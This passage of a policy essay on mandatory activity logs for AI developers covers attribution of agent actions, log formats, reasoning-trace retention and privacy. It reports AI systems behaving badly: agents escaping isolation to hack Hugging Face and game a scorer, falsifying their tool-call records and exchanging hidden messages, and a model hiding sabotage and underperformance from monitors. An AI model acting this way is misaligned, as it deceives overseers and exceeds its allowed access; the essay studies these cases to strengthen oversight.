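| Use of a high-privilege tool | A model calls the tool | Tool, target, permission used |
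| **Modification events** | | |
| Training run | The run starts, stops, or restarts with new settings | Starting checkpoint, versions of code and data, settings, checkpoints produced |
| Change to training data or reward signals | The change enters a version that a run will use | Old and new versions, reason, approver |
| Promotion of a checkpoint | Staff, customers or the public gain access to it | Test results, permitted uses, approver |
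| Edit to a system prompt or safety filter | The edit goes live | Old and new versions, products affected, approver |
| Copying of weights | A person or program copies them, in whole or in part | Amount of data, source, destination |
| **Events that protect the log** | | |
| Change to access rights | Someone grants, raises or removes them | Account, rights, duration |
| Access to the log, or a change to logging | Someone reads, pauses, restarts or deletes a log | Log affected, reason |

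PCI DSS can refer to "administrative access" because computer systems generally have a recognised administrator role. "High-privilege tool" has no settled meaning, so a rule should define it by what the tool can do. The definition could cover any tool that can change training code or data, start a training run, read weights, grant permissions or send data outside the company. A tool that only searches the staff handbook would not count. This logging requirement should also cover released models, since engineers keep using those models for sensitive work after launch.

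A reward signal is a score that training software gives to a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If an engineer edits the scoring program so that confident answers score higher, the model may become more confident even when it is wrong. The edit could be as important as a new dataset, but a log of data files alone would not record it. Ojewale and colleagues include in their audit trail the sources of human feedback and any separate model that produces the scores during training.

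Logging copies of model weights is also complicated because legitimate copying is routine. A developer loads a copy onto each server that runs the model, so thousands of entries a day might only reflect heavy demand. A rule could allow short summaries for copying to approved servers and require a full entry for any other destination. The amount of data copied matters because a thief could take a large file in small pieces.

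The schedule omits ordinary customer conversations with a released model. Logging brief metadata for each conversation would help detect misuse, but recording the words exchanged raises a separate privacy question. A developer's risk analysis could add events to the schedule, as under HIPAA, but should not be able to remove any.

### Attribution when agents do the work

HIPAA requires organisations to assign each user a unique name or number for "identifying and tracking user identity". If six nurses share one log-in, nobody can tell which of them opened a chart. AI agents create a similar problem when they work through a shared service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If twenty engineers' agents edit code through one such account, the log records every edit under the same name.

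According to WithPCI, an online copy of PCI DSS, requirement 8.6.1 lets people work directly through a system account only in exceptional circumstances. Management must approve the use, and every action must be attributable to an individual. The requirement became mandatory after 31 March 2025. It concerns interactive use, meaning a person working through the account, so an agent running unattended on the same account may fall outside it even if a person assigned the task.

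HHS's proposed identifiers for software would help distinguish one agent from another, but would not show who had set the agent to work.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a working system whose agents checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. About four in five cases went through on the same day without manual work. The company's process for granting access assumed human employees with defined jobs, so by default the agents ran on service accounts with far more access than their tasks needed. When one agent's findings influenced another's decision, it was unclear who had made that decision.

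The system logged the agents' tool calls, but these could not be traced to the applicants' cases. The problem was found through internal audit, not simulated attacks. This is one team's account of one system, but it shows that a system can keep logs and still lack the information an auditor needs. The team concluded that the main evidence should come from messages between agents, more than from individual calls to the model.

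To avoid this problem, each record has to include the chain of responsibility. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* divides the chain into five layers: the person who made the request, the organisation that configured the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool that carries out the action. Each session can have its own identifier and a "parent" field naming the session that started it. A reviewer who finds a suspicious file edit can then follow the parent fields back to a person. If every entry also includes that person's user number, the reviewer can still identify them when an entry in between is lost.

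The chain may branch or merge, as when two agents contribute to the same file, so the format has to allow more than one parent. It may also lead to the wrong person, because an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions may carry them out with the permissions of an employee who did not want this. *Authorization Architectures* therefore treats the source of information and the source of authority as separate trails. An investigator would need to know which pages and documents the agent had read before it acted.

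Agents can also exchange information outside the chain. In July 2026, OpenAI models that should have stayed isolated during internal security tests got around the restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent investigation that found roughly 1,200 agents using an internal software repository to exchange messages they should not have shared. It also found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

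Parent fields would not show such contact, but the repository's own log could if it recorded which agent read or wrote each file. The spoofed calls are a reason to have the tool, rather than the agent, write the entry for each tool call, because a log compiled from the agent's transcript might list actions that never took place.

### What recent log formats cover, and how far researchers have tested them

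Three recent proposals each cover part of the schedule. Ojewale and colleagues focus on how a model changes, while MedLog, a medical project, focuses on how people and programs use one. Kainan and Hershman's format, agentic process evidence, links an agent's session to the result it produced.

In the log format from Ojewale and colleagues, every entry has an event number, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. It also has a free-form field for other details and fields that help detect tampering. During fine-tuning, the log records the start and end of the run, test results and each saved checkpoint. The format has only one field for the actor and none for a parent, so a developer would have to record the chain from person to sub-agent in the free-form field. Companies might record it there in different ways or leave it out.

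They built a small open-source program to show that the design was feasible and explained how it would help in two imagined investigations, but did not report a trial at a company. The program records a training run only if an engineer adds a short piece of code to the training script, so a run goes unrecorded if the engineer forgets the code or deliberately leaves it out. A legal duty to keep logs would work better if the software that allocates chips to training runs wrote the first entry, because engineers on a large system can't easily avoid using that software.

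MedLog has had much more practical testing. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a record for each call to a model, with nine fields:

- a header with times and event identifiers
- the model and its version
- the user
- the target, such as a patient
- the inputs
- internal artifacts, such as retrieved documents
- the outputs
- outcomes, such as what happened to the patient
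- feedback from users

At a minimum, the user field identifies the program that called the model directly. Where possible, it also lists the people and programs whose requests led to that call. The system opens the record when the call begins and adds to it later, so a failed call still leaves an entry.

Four pilots used MedLog. At a hospital in Bern, it logged warnings that intensive-care patients might deteriorate, producing 223,840 records for 212 patients over 114 days. Pilots in Ho Chi Minh City (tetanus monitoring) and San Diego (sepsis reporting) each produced fewer than 4,000 records. A New York system that predicted whether patients would attend appointments produced about 2.9 million records in 244 days.

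The Bern records showed that 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of a patient's admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians. The records also showed a fault that staff could not see, in which the predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results grew older, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours.

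These results are good evidence that a common format can work in busy institutions and reveal problems in use. They are much weaker evidence about logging modification events. A MedLog record identifies the model version but does not log each step in making it, and a hospital's prediction system can act in far fewer ways than an agent with access to training code.

Kainan and Hershman link records of an AI agent's use to the code changes that result. Their agent log lists prompts, tool calls and replies in order. When the agent's work results in a code change, a separate signed statement links the change to every session that affected it and names an accountable owner. If the statement is missing or its signature fails, the release system blocks the change. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the statement since signing, but not that it is complete or true. The paper does not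 report these components in operation.

Some fields that an AI rule would need are optional in this format, including the parent session, the human reviewers and the model used. A rule for developers should make the parent session and the model mandatory, along with the reviewers wherever the rule requires approval. It could also adopt the format's distinction between the model requested and the model that ran, because a service may substitute another version, and an investigator who saw only the requested name would then identify the wrong one.

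### Example: an agent alters a training pipeline

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to stop a training run from crashing on long conversations. The agent passes the task to a sub-agent, which cuts the maximum length of a training conversation from 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 4,000. The crashes stop, but the new limit also removes most of the examples in which a user pushes for help with a weapon over many messages and the model keeps refusing. Three weeks later, testers find that the newest model gives in more often during long conversations.

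Under the schedule above, the log might contain these entries. The names and values are invented.

| Time | Event | Who acted | Chain | Object and details | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 14:02 | Use of unreleased model | Engineer u-1047 | u-1047 | Session s-881; agent a-17 running checkpoint k-412; project "crash repair" | Allowed |
| Mon 14:09 | Use of high-privilege tool | Agent a-17 | u-1047 → s-881 | Starts sub-agent a-18 in session s-882, with permission to edit the pipeline | Allowed |
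| Mon 14:16 | Change to training data | Sub-agent a-18, through service account svc-code | u-1047 → s-881 → s-882 | Change c-553: length limit from 8,000 to 4,000 | Saved |
| Mon 15:20 | Approval of change | Engineer u-2210 | u-2210 | Change c-553; reason "prevents crashes" | Approved |
| Mon 16:05 | Training run | Scheduler, through service account svc-train | u-1047 | Run r-309; starts from k-412; includes c-553 | Started |
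| Fri 11:30 | Promotion of checkpoint | Manager u-3302 | u-3302 | Checkpoint k-430 from run r-309, to the staff coding assistant; test report e-96 | Approved |

If the user field held only the service account's name, the third entry would show that svc-code had altered a file at 14:16, but not which agent had made the edit, since dozens might have been using that account. With the entries as logged, an investigator can trace the edit to session s-882, then to s-881 and engineer u-1047. The approval shows that u-2210 accepted the change, and the entry for run r-309 shows that the change reached the model. Without the run entry, an investigator could not tell whether the edit had affected training or remained in an unused file.

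People reading these records could still disagree about who caused the change. Engineer u-1047 started the work but may have asked only for the crashes to be fixed. The sub-agent chose the new limit, and u-2210 approved it, perhaps without realising which examples it would remove. An investigator would need the wording of the request to find out whether u-1047 had suggested a shorter limit, and might want the sub-agent's reasoning trace to see why it picked 4,000. A list of the files the sub-agent read could show whether the number came from somewhere else, such as an old bug report that recommended it.

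### Why changes to a model are harder to interpret

In accounting software, by comparison, a programmer might raise the threshold for a second signature on invoices from $1,000 to $10,000. An auditor can read the new line of code, work out which invoices no longer need the second signature, and enter a test invoice for $5,000 to confirm it.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how fully different kinds of systems supply the six types of evidence needed to reconstruct a decision. Software that follows fixed rules fully supplies five by design, while systems of AI agents fully supply none. These scores come from Solozobov's own analysis, not from tests on working systems. But anyone with the rules and the inputs can usually reproduce a rule-based decision, which is why the invoice test works.

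An auditor can read the edit to the training pipeline as easily as the edit to the invoice rule, but its effect is harder to see because it comes through a training run that adjusts a very large number of weights. Comparing the weights before and after would show that many had changed, but not that the model had become more likely to give in to repeated requests. The auditor has to test the model's behaviour, and could easily miss the problem by testing only short conversations.

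The same run usually includes other changes. If run r-309 included new data and a revised reward signal as well as the shorter limit, any one of these changes, or several together, could have weakened the model's refusals. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another.

To find the cause, the developer could repeat the run without change c-553 and compare the two models. For a large model, this might occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Repeating the run with a smaller model would use less computing power, but that model might not develop the same weakness.

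A promotion entry should therefore link to test results for both the new checkpoint and the one it replaces, and the developer should keep both checkpoints for later testing. In the example, investigators could then run the long-conversation test on k-412 and k-430. If k-430 gave in more often than k-412, they could limit their search to run r-309, including the changes that went into it.

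## Deciding whether to keep the model's reasoning traces

None of the three older rules was written for a record like the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. A trace can show why an agent did something, which a log of its actions usually cannot. But in experiments, traces have often left out what influenced the model, and some kinds of training make them less informative. A sensible rule would require developers to keep every trace from their riskiest internal uses and a sample of the others, without penalising them for what the traces contain.

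### How a trace differs from other records

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text so far, including its own. It can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so developers train reasoning models to write intermediate steps before answering. The model then uses those steps much as a person uses scratch paper.

An agent reasons repeatedly during a task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a format in which each message from the model has up to three parts: hidden reasoning, visible text and a tool call. The tool's output arrives as the next message, and the model then writes more reasoning. The reasoning trace of a long task is therefore a series of passages separated by actions.

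In the earlier example of the altered training pipeline, a log entry shows that a sub-agent cut the length limit to 4,000 tokens. The software that saved the change wrote the entry, so it is accurate unless the software failed or someone tampered with the entry. In its trace, the sub-agent might also have written that 4,000 tokens would cover most conversations. That statement could be mistaken, or it could omit the old bug report where the sub-agent got the number.

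An accountant's note explaining an odd payment can be incomplete in the same way. But accountants usually write such notes after deciding, with a reader in mind, while a model writes its trace before it acts, and the trace helps determine what it does. An auditor can also ask the accountant to say more. A new session with the same model normally has no memory of the old one, so any reasons it gives later are little more than guesses.

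Some models also write explanations for people to read. *Are 'AI doctors' becoming more transparent than human ones?* (Zohny, 2025) argues that Google's medical system AMIE is in some ways more transparent than human clinicians, because it sets out its reasoning step by step and cites clinical guidelines. These explanations are closer to the accountant's note than to a trace. In MedLog, the medical logging format, Noori and colleagues put raw traces in the field for internal artifacts and the rationales distilled from them in the field for outputs. An AI rule needs the same distinction, or a developer could comply by saving only explanations that the model wrote afterwards.

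### What traces add to an investigation

A log of actions would not show why the agent in the earlier case sent an email disclosing information it should not have. The agent might have misread the request, followed hidden instructions on a web page, or understood the task and chosen a bad way to do it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts an agent's errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and a reasoning trace can help an investigator tell these apart. Public incident databases rarely contain traces, because reporting is voluntary and traces can be sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that developers and deployers retain such information and give it to investigators on request.

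The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the best example so far of what reasoning traces can add to a record of actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces. The traces and the agents' messages to each other suggested that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. From their actions alone, an outsider might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. Many of them had impossible tasks, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. This matters for prevention because locking away the answers would have left the broken tasks and the motive to cheat in place.

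The traces also helped reveal tampering. Some agents had falsified the record of their tool calls, but they showed little interest in altering their traces, and one wrote in its trace that a test of the falsification had worked. An investigator with both records could check one against the other. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsification.

Keeping reasoning traces does not stop an attack if nobody reads them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the hack while it was happening. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the activity had it been running.

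### Whether traces mention what influenced the answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. They can't observe that reasoning directly, so a common test is to introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 influenced answers from the five hints in the table. The sixth hint, which reordered the answer choices, influenced too few answers for a useful comparison.

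| Hint | Influenced answers | Share of traces acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

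Overall, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not clearly better. Traces acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often, which is somewhat reassuring for a safety log, but about a fifth of those traces still left the hint out.

Young reports that in an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, traces acknowledged using hints only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, their traces mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judge used a broader definition.

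The measured faithfulness rate depends heavily on the counting method. The overall rate was 69.7% with the judge and 82.6% when Young first searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge looked for signs that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Writing a particular faithfulness score into law would be unwise while two reasonable methods can disagree this much.

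Critics also question whether mentioning a hint is a good test of a trace's faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint didn't affect its reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may create a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. To study this, researchers restart the model at different points in the trace and compare the answers it reaches. An investigator could do the same after an incident, but only if the developer had kept both the trace and the model version that wrote it.

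Young's comparison of traces with final answers may be the paper's most useful result for a logging rule. By a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of the answers users saw. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. A log of only the final answers would have lost most of this evidence.

A passage in which an agent plans to get around a control is therefore a strong lead, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong. These experiments used short questions, many of which a model can answer with little written reasoning, but an agent on a long task may have to write down more of its plan.

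Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can mislead:

- The model settles on an answer early and then writes a plausible justification. Planted hints can reveal this.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing, but the words don't reflect it. Researchers look for this by changing or removing parts of the trace and checking whether performance falls as expected.
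- The model hides information in its choice of words. If rewording the trace without changing its apparent meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact wording was doing hidden work.

No single test detects all three.

### How much traces help a monitor

A trace can help catch misconduct even if it is an imperfect account of the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which is how well someone reading the trace can detect what the model is doing.

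In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI grader score traces on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). They checked the grader on traces they had deliberately made worse, then applied it to several frontier models, which scored well. But the method measures ordinary behaviour, and the researchers say it can't replace tests in which a model tries to evade its monitor.

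Such tests have since produced worse results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its trace. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance and, in some cases, acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of secret codes in the traces and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

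The company also reports that Astra is better aligned, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags relied partly on traces, less revealing traces could explain some of the drop.

According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though the model's traces remained legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. A rule written now should anticipate that traces may become less useful and require an action log complete enough to work without them.

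Davies and Bearman also recommend that developers disclose how much better a monitor performs with the trace than with the agent's actions alone. All three companies already publish such a comparison, though in different ways. A legislature could use these comparisons to review a retention rule. If traces stopped helping monitors for several models in a row, monitoring alone would hardly justify the cost of keeping those models' traces, although investigators might still want them.

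### The incentive to produce cleaner traces

If a regulator could fine a developer whenever a stored trace showed a model considering fraud, the developer might train the model with a penalty for such passages. The model might then stop considering fraud, or it might still consider fraud but stop writing about it. Either change would avoid the penalty, so the developer could not tell from the penalty alone which had happened.

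Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it, as Ezell and colleagues recount. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train traces to "look nice", all else equal. This may not be enough, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* warns that training can also shape traces indirectly, with uncertain effects.

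The behavior of the Hugging Face agents hints that developers can keep reasoning traces revealing by not training on them. The agents went to great lengths to falsify their action records, yet seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces, though METR also considers other explanations.

A model may also change its trace if told it is being monitored. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding, from one evaluation, that just telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its trace disproportionately.

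If prosecutors, plaintiffs or journalists could use an alarming sentence in a saved reasoning trace against a developer, the developer would have a reason to train its models to write blander traces. A legal duty to keep traces would not create this pressure by itself, because saving text after a model has written it does not change the model's weights. A model might also learn about the duty from its training data, although a rule need not require developers to mention logging in every session.

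The law could reduce this pressure by separating the duty to keep traces from any penalty for their contents:

- A developer would face penalties for deleting, altering or failing to keep a required trace, but the text of a trace would not be a violation in itself.
- Harmful acts would remain punishable, and investigators could use traces to help explain them.
- The log entry for each training run would record whether any reward signal depended on the contents of traces, so that an auditor could look for the kind of training that Baker and colleagues studied.

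This would not remove the incentive entirely. A trace could show that managers knew about a dangerous habit and ignored it, and a regulator could hardly ignore that. Companies might respond by reading fewer traces, so a duty to keep them works better alongside a duty to review some of them. Private lawsuits would also remain a threat unless the statute limited the use of traces in court, but that limit could deprive injured people of evidence. On balance, a duty to keep traces seems much safer without penalties for their contents.

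### Trade secrets, personal data and unreadable reasoning

Developers have commercial reasons to hide traces, since rivals can train their own models on them. Traces can also contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But developers can keep traces without publishing them. Davies and Bearman propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the company.

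In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let the investigators read unredacted transcripts on its premises but limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from traces. METR had included more than 100 in its private report and paraphrased some of them for publication. A stored archive of traces would still attract thieves, so the developer would have to guard it much as it guards model weights.

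Traces also repeat personal data. If a user asks for help with a letter to an employer and mentions a hospital visit, the model may copy that detail into its trace and add a guess about the illness. Deleting the conversation but not the trace would leave the guess on file. This is a strong objection to keeping every customer's traces, but a weaker one to keeping traces from an agent that edits training code. Privacy law, which the next section covers, may require further limits.

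Some future models may not reason in readable text. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes designs that pass long lists of numbers, rather than words, from one step to the next, and researchers still find such numbers very hard to interpret. Competition could push developers toward these designs. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that abandoning readable reasoning might give similar performance at lower cost, even if everyone would be safer with readable traces. A duty to keep reasoning traces that applied only to readable text would slightly increase the incentive to abandon it.

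An activity-log rule could require each model's record to state whether the model can do substantial reasoning outside the trace. An auditor would then know how much weight to give a short trace. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to disclose enough about their designs for outside scientists to judge whether a model can reason this way. Storing the numbers the model computes outside the trace would do little good, and an activity-log rule is a poor place to ban a model design. For traces that drift into shorthand, the developer should keep the original as well as any translation.

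Customers of a hosted model often see only a summary of the reasoning trace, while the developer holds the original. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that outsiders have few ways to check whether such summaries are accurate. A bank that logged everything it received from the model would still lack the original, so the duty to keep traces should fall on whoever runs the model. That is usually the developer, but with an open-weight model it may be the customer. The bank's log and the developer's could share a session identifier, so that the bank could ask the developer to preserve the right trace after an incident.

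### Options for a retention rule

MedLog makes traces optional and lists several policies for capturing them: continuously, at random, when a risk signal appears, or more fully after a major update. The table compares five options for AI developers.

| Option | Detecting misuse | Reconstructing an incident | Evidence for an auditor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all traces | Good, if someone reviews them | Best | Good | Cost, privacy and the risk of theft |
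| Keep a random sample | Finds common problems, misses rare ones | Poor | Good for judging traces in general | Probably lacks the trace an investigator needs |
| Keep traces when an alert fires | Good for misuse that the alert recognises | Good if the alert comes in time | Weak, because the monitor selects the evidence | Misses whatever the monitor misses |
| Keep traces of high-risk internal use | Good for staff and internal agents | Good inside the company | Good for internal controls | No help with customers' misuse |
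| Keep only a fingerprint | None | None | Shows whether a trace disclosed later is complete | Cannot restore deleted text |

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A random sample of 1% would probably have kept around seven of their traces, enough to suggest a motive but unlikely to include those of the main coordinators. A sample should also consist of whole sessions, because single passages from hundreds of different tasks would be hard to interpret.

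Keeping traces only after an alert would have depended on getting an alert, and OpenAI's trace monitoring was not running. Even when alerts work, the developer needs a temporary store of recent traces, since much of the relevant reasoning comes before the suspicious act. In the training-pipeline example, testers noticed the weaker refusals three weeks after the edit. A temporary store that held only one week of traces would by then have deleted the sub-agent's reason for choosing 4,000 tokens.

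A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a trace, and any change to the text produces a different code. If the developer stores the code when the model finishes writing, an auditor can later check that nobody has removed a paragraph. Numbering the fingerprints would also show whether the developer had withheld a whole trace. These checks are useful when only the developer holds the text, but an unaltered trace may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

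Combining these options would work better than using any one alone. Developers would keep complete traces for sessions that involve unreleased models, versions without safeguards or high-privilege tools, which are the three use events in the earlier schedule. These sessions pose the greatest risk inside the company and usually involve less customer data. Solozobov suggests similar levels for decision records in general: lightweight entries with only the required fields, sampled entries, and full records.

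For other use, the developer would keep any traces connected to an alert and a small random sample of the others, enlarged for a while after each major update. It would fingerprint every trace and hold those outside these two groups briefly before automatically deleting them. After a reported incident, it would have to preserve all related traces not yet deleted, including those from parent sessions and sub-agents.

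## Protecting users and staff whose activity is logged

A hospital's activity log can record that a nurse opened a chart without copying the chart's contents, but an AI developer may have to log the text itself to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, so a full-text log is itself a sensitive database. A rule could limit the privacy risk by requiring full text for a developer's riskiest internal uses but only metadata for most customers.

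### When the log is the sensitive record

PCI DSS restricts the card data that logs may contain. A merchant may not keep a card's security code after the bank has authorised a payment, even in encrypted form. It must also make full card numbers unreadable wherever it stores them, including in logs and backups. A programmer who copies whole payment messages into a log while debugging would put the merchant in breach.

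Software can find most card numbers by their length and built-in check digit, but the private parts of a conversation have no similar marker. For example, "My sister still doesn't know about the baby" is private, yet it contains no name, number or address that software could search for.

Hospitals that use AI now have this problem too. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (Dhiman, 2026) warns that logs of prompts and answers create new copies of patient data in places that are easy to overlook, and recommends redacting a clinical assistant's logs or switching them off. But it also says auditors should be able to reconstruct who saw which patient data through the assistant, including the prompts and retrieved documents. They can't do that if the hospital has switched off its prompt log.

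A log can avoid holding some sensitive content by storing pointers to it instead of copies. When an input such as a scan or a genome is too large to copy, Noori and colleagues' MedLog records an identifier that leads back to the original. A hospital could do the same with charts, so that an auditor reading the log would need separate permission to open one. But this may not work for a question typed into a chatbot, because there may be no other copy to point to.

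Metadata can also be revealing. A log without any message text could still show that someone used an addiction-counselling chatbot at three every morning for a month.

### The New York Times case

A copyright dispute is the clearest test so far of what happens to stored conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers joined. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the evidence disputes, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted.

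According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, but not users of the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days and API text after 30 days, but the order suspended both practices.

OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who refused in June to narrow the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Companies under a log mandate would face the same difficulty, since they usually can't tell whether a user is deleting a chat for privacy or to destroy evidence.

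The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of named web domains, wherever the users were. In October, OpenAI still held data from April to September 2025, which could include chats that American users had deleted in June. Only a small legal and security team could access this data.

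The second dispute was about older conversations. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. They wanted to see the whole sample, while OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant chats.

OpenAI (2025) objected to the order to produce every chat in the sample, citing the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims. That would be 200 to 1,200 chats. OpenAI proposed to find them with search terms and by matching runs of words against the publishers' articles. For the rest, classifiers (programs that sort conversations by topic or purpose) could show how people used ChatGPT without anyone reading the text.

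OpenAI also argued that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers does not make a chat private, because medical details, trading strategies and confidential source code remain. Removing these identifiers does not guarantee anonymity either. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches.

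The Times replied in a statement to Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and a protective order would restrict their use. Wang found that even chats with no trace of a news article were relevant, because OpenAI's fair-use defence relied partly on people using ChatGPT for other things, and those chats were evidence of how they used it.

Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. National Law Review reports that he accepted users' privacy interests as sincere but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect them. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications"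 to the company.

About ten days after Stein's ruling, Judge Wang called OpenAI's redactions of identifying details "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). OpenAI's lawyers had thought the same procedure removed too little.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, again with identifying details removed. The litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes the order. The logs in both sets date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

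In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News who accused the company of hiding and destroying evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers allege in their motion that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them. OpenAI had told the court that it stores old chats in compressed form and must decompress them before searching their text.

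OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied with the order for 20 million chats and set access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant ones. In an October 2026 brief, OpenAI said that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample and that the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates (summarised in PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). At the start of November, the parties were still waiting for a summary-judgment ruling, which could settle some questions without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

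If the count of 24 is right, nearly all the people whose chats were handed over had nothing to do with the dispute. But the publishers could hardly have checked such a number if OpenAI had chosen which chats they saw. Divorce lawyers, business rivals and prosecutors could make similar demands for a log kept for safety unless the statute limited such demands.

The case also drew attention to how much data OpenAI had kept voluntarily. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. A mandate would take away the choice not to collect it, so its drafters would have to justify each kind of data they made developers keep.

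### What the GDPR allows

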